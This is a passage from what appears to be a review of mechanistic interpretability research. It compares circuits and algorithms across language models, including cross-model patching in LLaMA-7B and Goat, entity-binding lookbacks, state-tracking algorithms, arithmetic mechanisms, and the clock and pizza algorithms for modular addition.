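In Goat and FLoat, where the base circuit falls short of the full model, the researchers repeated the search from scratch. Each new circuit had 175 entries and included 54 of the original 72, far more than chance would produce. LLaMA-7B and Goat share 27 value fetchers, for instance, while two random sets of those sizes would share about three. But each new circuit lacks a quarter of the original, and without repeated searches in LLaMA-7B itself, it is unclear how much of that loss is noise in the method.

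Prakash et al. infer from the larger circuits that fine-tuning added components. The sizes are weak evidence for this, because the researchers chose the starting number of heads, 90 for LLaMA-7B and 200 for each of the other models. Pruning then removed only 18 heads from LLaMA-7B's circuit and 25 from each of the others. Another result suggests that some of the extra heads were already useful before fine-tuning. When the researchers kept only Goat's circuit in LLaMA-7B, which had not had Goat's arithmetic training, accuracy rose to 77 per cent, higher than with the full model or with LLaMA-7B's own circuit.

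### Patching from one model into another

To find out which step had improved, the team introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another. They ran Goat and LLaMA-7B on the same prompt, stored the output of one group of heads in Goat, and pasted it into the same heads in LLaMA-7B.

Patching Goat's value-fetcher outputs into LLaMA-7B made it as accurate as Goat. Patching in Goat's position-transmitter outputs also helped considerably, though less. Patching from FLoat gave the same pattern.

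The value-fetcher result does not pinpoint where the improvement arises. These heads write the answer to the output, and where they attend in Goat depends on all of Goat's earlier layers, so their output would contain the gain whichever earlier step produced it. The position-transmitter result is more specific, because LLaMA-7B's own value fetchers did better once they received Goat's version of the position.

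The method depends on Goat having been fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B. Goat inherited the directions in which LLaMA-7B writes information, so LLaMA-7B's later layers can use the output of Goat's attention heads. A copy retrained from a different seed would probably write in other directions, as the first layers from different seeds did in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

These results are good evidence that arithmetic training kept an existing mechanism and made it more accurate. They don't show whether the mechanism depends on the training seed, because all four models come from one pretraining run. Head (24,5) is a value fetcher in Goat and FLoat because they inherited it from LLaMA-7B. A LLaMA-7B pretrained from another seed might use different heads or depend less on position. The study also covers only one task and three fine-tuned models, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

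### How models bind and retrieve entities

The box study left open how the value fetchers use a position to find the right object. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, proposed an answer based on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a mechanism they call a lookback, the model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, is stored alongside the information to be retrieved, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the later token that will need the payload. An attention head at that token forms its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses, and retrieves the payload whose address matches the pointer.

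In each story, two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second, and the question is what Carla believes her cup contains. The model first uses "Carla" and "cup" to look up the drink's position, which is second. It then uses that position to look up the word "coffee".

The researchers tested this by patching in the last token's residual stream from a story in which Carla comes first and pours tea. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer for both stories. Patching after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea". The last token's residual stream therefore encodes the drink's position in the order before it encodes the drink itself.

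Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave matching results, although the team patched whole residual vectors in these models and did not look for specific directions. On a second collection of stories, the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct were similar but the directions differed significantly. Even one model can therefore use different parts of the residual stream for the same steps.

Position works less well in lists of more than two or three items. In follow-up tests of the 2024 circuit with seven boxes, patching the position transmitters produced the object at the predicted position in at most 38 per cent of cases. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined lists of up to 20 items and found two more mechanisms. A shorter example shows how they told the three mechanisms apart. The original prompt is "Eva likes tea, Max likes soup, Lena likes rice, Omar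 likes figs. What does Omar like?" They would patch in the last token's activations from "Max likes tea, Eva likes rice, Lena likes soup, Omar likes figs. What does Eva like?"

| Mechanism | What the patch carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | soup |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Eva | tea |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "rice" | rice |

An answer of "figs" would mean that the patch had no effect.

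The reflexive mechanism exists because attention only reaches backwards. When the model processes "Omar", "figs" has not yet appeared, so the model cannot store the link between them at "Omar". Instead, it stores a pointer to "Omar" at "figs" and uses that to answer "Who likes figs?" The box prompts also put the object before its box. But in the published examples of the 2024 tests, the right answer to the second prompt never appears in the original one, so a pointer to that object would have had nothing to match, and tests of this form could not have detected a reflexive mechanism.

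In Gemma 2 2B, Google's small open model, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of a 20-item list but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the score of item i as

Y(i) = w · N(i; p, σ²) + u · [i = l] + v · [i = r]

where p, l and r are the items that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve around p, which is wider for items in the middle. The weights u and v depend on where l and r are in the list.

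This mixture matched the model's output with a score of 0.95, where 1 means identical distributions. Exact position alone scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 from giving every item the same probability. This is a strict test of the positional account because it makes no allowance for near misses. Blurred position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which part of the item the question asked for.

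The explanation changed from position alone to a mixture of mechanisms, and the same mixture appeared in all nine models tested, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. Position worked better in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) supports the idea of retrieval on demand. It reports that Qwen and Pythia models reread a binding from its source when a question requires it, instead of holding it in a permanent slot. This conclusion is based partly on how quickly the decodable signal fades as filler sentences follow.

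When the text changes which things belong together, models have to update their bindings. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) compares Gemma and Llama models on this harder task. Groups of heads had broadly similar roles in both families, with one group helping to find the right place and another retrieving the answer. But Gemma models matched information in the queries with that in the keys, while Llama models relied mostly on the keys. Developers trained the two families separately on different data, so the comparison cannot show whether the difference comes from the architecture, the data or the seed.

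### Cases in which fine-tuning changed a circuit

Other studies report larger changes than the box study did. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares circuits before and after fine-tuning and finds that most added and deleted edges are in the middle layers, while the earliest layers hardly change. Each circuit contains the edges that score above the 95th percentile, so an edge can drop out just because other edges now score higher, even if its own effect is unchanged. Repeating the analysis on an unchanged model would also add and remove some edges, so the concentration of changes in the middle layers is more informative than their total number.

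*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes attention heads that are in the circuits of models trained for reasoning but not in those of their baseline models. The study ablates these "emergent" heads to test whether the trained model depends on them. Ablation can show that a head matters after training, but not that it did nothing before. The study attributes the change to the strengthening of specific heads, which is similar to what Prakash and colleagues found in Goat.

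Fine-tuning can also leave a mechanism in place but unused. The survey of related work in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which training on preferred responses bypassed a pretrained ability without removing it. Ablating the old circuit in that case would have little effect on behaviour, even though the circuit still existed.

Pretraining can also replace heads, as it did with (4,6) in Pythia-160m, and *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports substantial turnover among induction heads in three models of about a billion parameters. The stability of LLaMA-7B's circuit under fine-tuning therefore does not show how stable it was during pretraining.

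### Two algorithms for tracking a permutation

In the box task, objects stay where the text puts them. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) treats retrieving such fixed facts as a more limited class of problem than unconstrained state tracking, where each update acts on the result of all earlier ones. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied unconstrained state tracking. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to read a sequence of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and give the resulting order after each one.

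A simple example of what the models have to compute consists of three objects, A, B and C, in some order. The parity of an order is odd or even, depending on how many two-object swaps it takes to reach it from the starting order.

| Move | Order afterwards | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C | even |
| 1. Swap the first two | B A C | odd |
| 2. Swap the last two | B C A | even |
| 3. Swap the first and last | A C B | odd |
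| 4. Bring the last object to the front | B A C | odd |

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring moves instead of going through them one at a time, as a person probably would. One layer merges moves 1 and 2 into "send the first object to the end", and moves 3 and 4 into "swap the last two". The next layer merges these results into "swap the first two", which turns A B C into B A C. Each layer doubles the number of moves covered, so 100 moves need only seven layers, since 2⁷ is 128. A 12-layer model such as Pythia-160m could not process all 100 at one move per layer.

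The parity-associative algorithm first determines whether the result is odd or even. Moves 1, 2 and 3 are odd, and move 4 is even because it amounts to two swaps. Three odd moves make the result odd, which rules out A B C, B C A and C A B. The model can count odd moves in a few early layers, whatever the length of the sequence.

It then has to choose among B A C, A C B and C B A, for instance by working out which object comes last. After moves 1 and 2, A is last and the parity is even, so the order must be B C A. Moves 3 and 4 together bring the middle object to the end, so C finishes last, and the only odd order ending in C is B A C. This way of combining the halves is only an illustration. Li and colleagues do not specify this step, because different runs appear to learn different versions of it, which may rely on memorised cases.

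The researchers distinguished the algorithms in several ways:

- In parity-associative models, a simple linear classifier could read the parity from early layers. In associative models, it could do so only at the last layer or not at all.
- Patching the early part of a sequence at different layers showed that both types depend on progressively fewer tokens as depth increases. In parity-associative models, some patches in the middle layers restored part of the answer but not its parity.
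- Parity-associative models had heads that attended mainly to odd moves. In one three-object model, the clearest such head favoured odd moves at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3 per cent for the best candidate in an associative model.

These tests agreed, but Li and colleagues caution that the results are necessary but not sufficient evidence of each algorithm. Both types of model can be accurate at the lengths they were trained on, but associative models are generally more accurate on longer sequences.

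### What decided the algorithm

Two copies of pretrained Pythia-160m that started from identical weights and saw the same examples in a different order could still learn different algorithms. The odds of learning each algorithm depended strongly on the architecture and on what the model had already learned, but only weakly on its size.

| Starting point | Algorithm learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained or random weights | About half of each |
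| Pythia, pretrained | Mostly associative |
| Pythia, random weights | Mostly parity-associative |
| Either architecture, random weights, then documents with uneven mixes of permutations | Associative |
| Either architecture, random weights, then training on parity alone | Parity-associative |
| Pythia, pretrained, then training on parity alone | Parity-associative |

The words in the uneven documents were the six permutations of three objects, and their frequencies varied from document to document. The model was trained to predict the next word. Training on documents of completely random permutations did not change the proportions, so the effect comes from the structure of the documents rather than the extra training.

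Li and colleagues report no run that switched from one algorithm to the other while learning the main task. The two types already differed early in training. Parity-associative models first learned the parity for sequences of full length and only later the exact order, whereas associative models learned both together. However, for the comparisons in the table, the researchers classified each model after 10,000 steps by how well it handled different lengths, without waiting for all the signs to appear, so they could have missed a later switch in one of those runs. They describe parity training as converting pretrained Pythia from one type to the other, but that training came before the main task, so it changed which algorithm the model later learned.

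Runs that learned the same algorithm also differed in detail. For three objects, parity-associative models represented each order by its parity and by which of three clusters it belonged to. Each cluster paired one odd order with one even order, and the pairings varied from model to model. Several runs can therefore share the label "parity-associative", much as networks trained on modular addition are sorted into "clock" and "pizza" types, but the pairings have to be described separately for each run.

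The contrast with LLaMA-7B probably reflects what each model could do before fine-tuning. LLaMA-7B already solved two-thirds of the box problems, using a circuit that arithmetic training could build on. The permutation models had to acquire a mechanism during the training that Li and colleagues observed, when the order of the examples could still affect which one they acquired.

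## Arithmetic and number comparison in different model families

The Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues compared differ in size but share a tokenizer, an architecture and training data. Models from different developers usually differ in all three, so comparing them is a harder test of universality. Arithmetic is convenient for this test because each problem has one right answer and a researcher can change a single number without changing the rest of the prompt.

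### Comparing two numbers

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a student workshop paper, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether one number is greater than another. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No". Four are Qwen models, and the other two are instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

The researchers first patched activations between prompts with opposite answers, then used path patching to find which heads pass information to which others. They also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to see where in the model the "Yes" prompts separate from the "No" prompts. The table gives the two heads with the largest effects on prompts with four-digit numbers.

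| Model | Strongest head | Effect | Second head | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | (17,1) | 0.32 | (17,11) | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | (24,5) | 0.37 | (24,7) | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | (22,5) | 0.33 | (23,0) | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | (18,15) | 0.22 | (20,1) | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | (15,4) | 0.23 | (13,21) | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | (25,8) | 0.08 | (38,14) | 0.07 |

In the Qwen models, one or two heads seem to write a "greater than" signal. The two groups of prompts overlap in the residual stream entering the strongest head's layer, but separate in later layers. Neurons further up then raise the logit of "Yes" or "No". The Qwen models in the table have 28 or 36 layers, and the strongest head is always 61 to 67 per cent of the way up.

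The connections between heads vary more. The strongest connection Bhardia and colleagues measured scored 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B but only 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. The Qwen models therefore share a general arrangement, but not the detailed connections between heads.

In Llama, the two groups of prompts are already separate at layer 13, before the strongest head acts. In Gemma, they start to separate around layer 18, seven layers before the strongest head. The researchers conclude that these heads amplify an existing signal and that the computation is spread over many heads.

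The scores support the second conclusion for Gemma but not for Llama. Llama's strongest head has 2.6 times the effect of the next one, a wider margin than in any of the Qwen models. The researchers nevertheless left Llama out of the path-patching analysis because they saw no sharply distinguished heads in it. The test for separation also uses only the two directions of greatest variation, so it could miss a "greater than" signal that exists earlier in the Qwen models in a direction that accounts for little of the variance. A classifier trained on the whole residual stream would be more likely to detect it.

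Bhardia and colleagues acknowledge that Llama and Gemma may have a circuit that their tools could not isolate, but they maintain that the result counts against universality. The same analysis does produce different findings in different model families, but it is still unknown whether the underlying algorithms differ.

### Addition as a collection of narrow rules

Two studies of addition examined nearly the same models and reached conclusions that seem incompatible. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. It used prompts such as "226 – 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and all four basic operations, and kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly.

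Patching pointed to a circuit made up of a few attention heads and all the MLPs. In Llama3-8B, three heads contribute to every operation. One copies the first number to the last position, another copies the operator there, and the third copies the second number. The later MLPs then produce the answer. Replacing everything outside the circuit with averages preserved 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer relative to the highest logit.

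They then broke the later MLPs down into neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream and writes back a fixed vector scaled by that number. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for correct answers. Many of these respond to a simple pattern. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Another responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A program matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

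To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the prompts to which the rule applies fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Switching off the neurons for several rules that apply to the same prompt reduced accuracy further, and by much more than switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated rules. The researchers call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", in which each rule adds a little to the right answer and no single procedure computes it.

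The other three models gave similar results, and Llama3-70B resembled Llama3-8B most closely. However, the explanation covers only the problems a model gets right. Both Llama models answered 97 per cent of addition problems correctly in this range, while Pythia-6.9B answered 30 per cent correctly and GPT-J 23 per cent.

The researchers also tracked the rules through the training of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The neurons that implement rules in the final model appeared gradually. At the earlier checkpoints, those already present accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the rule neurons' total contribution. At every checkpoint, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

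This is good evidence of continuity within one training run. By contrast, head (4,6) in Pythia-160m gained and lost its role as a name mover. But the arithmetic analysis starts at the first checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, so it cannot exclude a different mechanism before then. It also covers only one seed.

### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of them right. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the residual stream at a number a is approximately

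h(a) = C · B(a)

where B(a) contains a itself and the pair cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix that they fit to the model's activations. Each pair places the number on a circle, and a adds a straight line, so the shape is a generalised helix. On the circle with period 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 share a position, because they have the same last digit.

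Such a representation turns addition into rotation. For 27 + 45, the first number is seven-tenths of the way round the circle with period 10, and the second is five-tenths. Together they make 1.2 turns, so the answer ends in 2. On the circle with period 100, the positions add up to 72 hundredths, which gives the tens digit, 7. Other researchers had already found this method, known as the clock algorithm, in small networks trained on modular addition.

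To test causality, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, replaced the model's activation at that number with a helix fitted to the activation from the original sum, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. In GPT-J, the helix raised it by 7.21 at the best layer, which is 86 per cent of the 8.34 rise from the original activation itself. The nine strongest principal components, which use as many parameters as the helix, raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no comparable effect, so the result does not come only from the helix's flexibility.

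The researchers then traced the computation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. About 1 per cent of the neurons are enough for the model to answer 80 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs of these neurons with fitted combinations of waves and straight lines, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real inputs.

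The central step is still missing. A network could combine two positions on a circle with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in GPT-J. The a + b helix also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. They suggest that Llama may use further algorithms, perhaps because its MLPs multiply two signals together while those of GPT-J and Pythia do not.

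### Whether the two accounts conflict

Kantamneni and Tegmark, like Nikankin and colleagues, attribute GPT-J's answer largely to MLP neurons in the later layers at the last position. Kantamneni and Tegmark also explain how the model represents the two numbers beforehand, while Nikankin and colleagues cover subtraction, multiplication and division as well as addition.

One neuron can fit both descriptions. For example, a neuron with activation cos(2π(a + b − 4)/10) would read the circle with period 10 and be most active when the sum ends in 4. Nikankin and colleagues' program compares the prompts that activate a neuron most with the prompts that a rule covers, so it would probably classify this neuron under "the result ends in 4". Removing it would reduce accuracy more on sums that end in 4 than on others. The ablations therefore show that such neurons matter, but not that they work independently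 of a larger calculation.

Periodic activity does not prove that the model rotates anything, because a collection of rules about remainders and last digits would also produce periodic activity. GPT-J's mistakes do not settle the question. More than 70 per cent of its wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10, which could result from an error in reading the circle with period 100 or from combining a correct rule for the last digit with an imprecise rule for the range.

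Researchers still disagree about how the contributions fit together. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism, and a neuron that responds to a single range, such as 150 to 180, is hard to explain with one repeating wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that a model may use the clock algorithm alongside other methods. The two accounts are compatible if the model builds a helix for the sum and its neurons respond to many narrow parts of that helix, but not if one algorithm, or no algorithm, is claimed to account for the whole answer.

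Later work gives some support to the idea of a shared calculation. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B used the same base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and 24-hour times. A mechanism that works across different tasks looks more like an algorithm than like rules memorised for particular sums. The circles in Llama's mechanism have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula leaves out 20 and 50, which might be another reason it fitted Llama less well.

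### Circuit analysis in a model with 70 billion parameters

Before these studies, it was unclear whether circuit analysis would work in large models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested it on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, by studying how the model answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D.

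Forty-five components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) produced 80 per cent of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's accuracy on the chosen topics. Some of the heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it.

It was less clear what the information in these heads meant. It appeared to represent a position in a list, such as "second item", and the researchers could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without loss. But with random letters in place of A to D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so the description was partly specific to the usual labels.

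The study showed that the tools work at this size, but it did not show whether circuits persist as models grow, because the smaller models had no working circuit to compare. Chinchilla models with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25 and 26 per cent when they had to give the letter of the correct answer, which is about the level of guessing, while the largest scored 68 per cent. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for a small network.

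Researchers have since applied causal analysis to other models of this size or larger, including Llama3-70B for arithmetic and Llama-3.1-405B for tracking beliefs. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026), which uses automated extraction, reports that circuits for modular arithmetic are 52 to 82 per cent structurally similar across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. That range is hard to interpret without baselines for extraction noise and chance.

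### Why differences between families are hard to explain

A difference between Qwen and Llama could have several causes, and the studies of arithmetic show how easily they get mixed up.

| Factor | Example | What a controlled comparison would do |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Llama 3 has single tokens for numbers up to 999, while Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits | Use one tokenizer for all models |
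| Architecture | GPT-J and Pythia have simpler MLPs than Llama | Change one part at a time |
| Training data | Developers train on different mixtures of text | Use the same text in the same order |
| Later training | Bhardia and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma | Compare models at the same stage |
| Size | Llama and Gemma were the two largest models in that study | Match sizes, or test several in each family |
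| Training seed | Each model comes from a single run | Train several copies of each design |

The tokenizer can change what an intervention does. In the four-digit comparisons, the second number starts six positions after the first in Qwen and Gemma but only four in Llama, which uses fewer tokens per number. Patching the position of the leading digit in Llama may therefore replace several digits at once. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold for models that tokenize each digit separately, since the written arithmetic methods people use depend on separating the digits.

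Agreement between families is easier to interpret than disagreement. If a mechanism recurs despite all these differences, none of them can be essential to it. But the models have to be reasonably independent. GPT-J and Pythia were both trained on a public dataset called the Pile, so finding helices in both is weaker evidence about the influence of data than finding them in Llama and either of the two.

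Which models count as similar also depends on the measure. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) groups tasks by how well the circuit for one works on the others, then compares the groupings between models. The groupings for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B correlate at 0.95 to 0.98, while those for Llama-3.1-8B correlate with the other models' at only 0.45 to 0.59. Gemma resembles Qwen on this measure, although it differed from Qwen the most in the number comparisons. Both results can hold because two models can have similar relations between tasks even if they carry out each task differently.

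*What, Where, and How* (2026) studies a Qwen and a DeepSeek model that process computer code. Both models have circuits for the same concepts, but the processing peaks around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. The paper acknowledges that comparing two models is not enough to determine whether the data, the course of training, the architecture or the initial weights caused the difference.

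*Convergent Evolution* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison by varying the data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). Periodic representations of numbers appeared throughout its language models, but only some combinations of these choices produced representations in which a linear classifier could separate groups of numbers. In models trained only on addition, the tokenizer determined whether the periodic structure emerged. When each number was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representation varied randomly with the optimizer. Both studies of addition in large models used single-token numbers, so the form of the helix and how a model uses it may be less universal than the periodic structure.

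A complete experiment would train several seeds for each combination of choices and measure how much circuits differ between those seeds. A difference between architectures could be attributed to the architecture only if it exceeded this variation. Training that many large models would be very expensive, and the nine seeds of Pythia go up to only 410 million parameters. Those models are probably too small for a useful test of ordinary addition, since even Pythia-6.9B gets just 30 per cent of sums with numbers up to 300 right. Small networks trained only on modular addition avoid this problem, because researchers can train hundreds of them that all solve the task.

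## Modular addition: the clock and pizza algorithms

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number called the modulus. On a clock, the modulus is 12. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. With a modulus of p, the inputs a and b run from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. There are only p² possible input pairs, so researchers can test a trained network on all of them.

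*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found the clock algorithm in small transformers trained on modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described a second method, the pizza algorithm, in very similar networks. These two results make modular addition an obvious test of universality.

### Numbers on circles

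The network receives each number as a token and looks up a vector for it, called its embedding. The embeddings start out random, so at first the vector for 7 is no closer to the one for 8 than to the one for 50. By the end of training, the embeddings form circles in several different planes. In each plane, the number a sits at

E(a) = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the circle's frequency, and it determines how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. If p = 13 and k = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours. If k = 2, they are two places apart, so the neighbours of 0 are 6 and 7. Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle, which leaves 56 different frequencies when p = 113.

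A circle suits this task because adding 1 is the same rotation wherever it starts, and p such rotations lead back to the beginning.

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. It soon memorised those pairs, but its accuracy on the others stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) before rising to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

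The circles developed well before accuracy on new pairs rose. At each checkpoint, the researchers removed the finished network's frequencies from the logits and measured how much performance on the training pairs fell. The drop began to grow around epoch 1,400, so the network was already replacing memorised answers with the circular method. After about epoch 9,400, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the remaining memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose. Someone who compared checkpoints by accuracy alone would date the circuit thousands of epochs too late.

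### The clock

The clock adds the angles of the two numbers, using the cosine identity that Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for in GPT-J and its counterpart for the sine:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

The network then compares the resulting point with the position of every possible answer c, which gives the logit

cos(w(a+b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) · sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

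If p is prime, this equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c.

An attention head can compute the products because it multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, two of the four heads do this, each at a single frequency. The MLP also contributes to the products.

That network uses five frequencies and adds their logits together. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in its logits. Deleting the five frequencies from the logits reduced performance to chance, while deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

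The researchers repeated the analysis on four retrained copies. All of them appeared to use the same algorithm, but with other frequencies.

| Training run | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Across the ten pairs of runs, there are three shared frequencies in total. If each run had picked its frequencies at random from the 56, the expected total would be 2.8.

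This is expected from the symmetry of the task. Suppose we relabel each number by multiplying it by 5, modulo 113. Since 5a + 5b = 5(a + b), the relabelled task is still modular addition, but every circle has a different frequency. With a prime modulus, a suitable multiplier turns any frequency into any other. Random initial weights don't favour any token, so no frequency has a built-in advantage.

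Unlike head indices, which are only labels, frequencies affect which wrong answers get high logits. On the circle with frequency 14, for instance, the answers closest to the right one are 8 above and 8 below it. Two retrained copies can therefore share the algorithm and still differ in their internal computation and outputs.

### The pizza

The pizza starts from the same circles but averages the two embeddings instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average is the midpoint between the two numbers:

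½(E(a) + E(b)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The vector on the right points at half the angle of the answer. The factor in front depends on how far apart a and b are. It is 1 if they are equal and close to 0 if they are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, which puts their midpoint near the centre. For a given answer, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The disc is therefore divided into slices, with two opposite slices for each answer, which is why the algorithm is named after a pizza.

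The network now has to double the angle. Doubling also removes the ambiguity that arises when the factor in front is negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. This shifts the angle by half a turn, and doubling makes the shift a full turn, which leaves the result unchanged.

A network can double an angle t approximately by using absolute values:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

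The two sides agree exactly at multiples of 45 degrees and differ by at most 0.17 elsewhere. Absolute values are easy for an MLP whose neurons pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, because two such neurons with opposite inputs add up to an absolute value. Applying the approximation to the midpoint's first and second coordinates, m₁ and m₂, gives

|m₁| − |m₂| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b))

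and a similar combination gives the sine. The last step is the same as in the clock, so the logit for c is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends only on the distance between a and b.

Trained networks spread the doubling over many neurons. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints at a particular angle, φ, and writes its output at an angle of almost exactly 2φ. If the neurons' preferred angles are spread evenly round the circle, the sum of their outputs approximates an integral that equals ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c)), apart from the distance factor. In the network they studied most closely, the sum was within 3 to 5 per cent of the exact integral.

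### Why networks combine several circles

With p = 13, a = 2 and b = 8, the right answer is 10. On the circle with frequency 1, 2 and 8 are six places apart, nearly opposite each other, so the pizza factor |cos(6π/13)| is only about 0.12. The clock algorithm's logit for 10 exceeds its logits for the closest wrong answers, 9 and 11, by 0.115. The pizza algorithm's lead is 0.12 times as large, about 0.014, and a little noise elsewhere in the network could reverse it.

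On the circle with frequency 2, the same two numbers are neighbours, and the pizza factor is about 0.97. The closest wrong answers on this circle are 3 and 4.

| Wrong answer | Circle | Clock's lead | Pizza's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Frequency 1 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| 11 | Frequency 2 | 0.432 | 0.419 |
| 11 | Both added | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 4 | Frequency 1 | 1.971 | 0.238 |
| 4 | Frequency 2 | 0.115 | 0.111 |
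| 4 | Both added | 2.09 | 0.35 |

When the pizza algorithm uses both circles, the right answer's smallest lead over any wrong answer is 0.35, about 25 times its smallest lead on the first circle alone. Each circle compensates for the other's weak cases, which are pairs of inputs that lie opposite each other and wrong answers that lie close to the right one.

The clock has only the second problem, but it is severe when p is large. With p = 113 and frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a logit of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the logits from the two frequencies rules it out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) found that in networks that learn their own embeddings, the number of frequencies grows only logarithmically with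 p.

### Evidence for two algorithms

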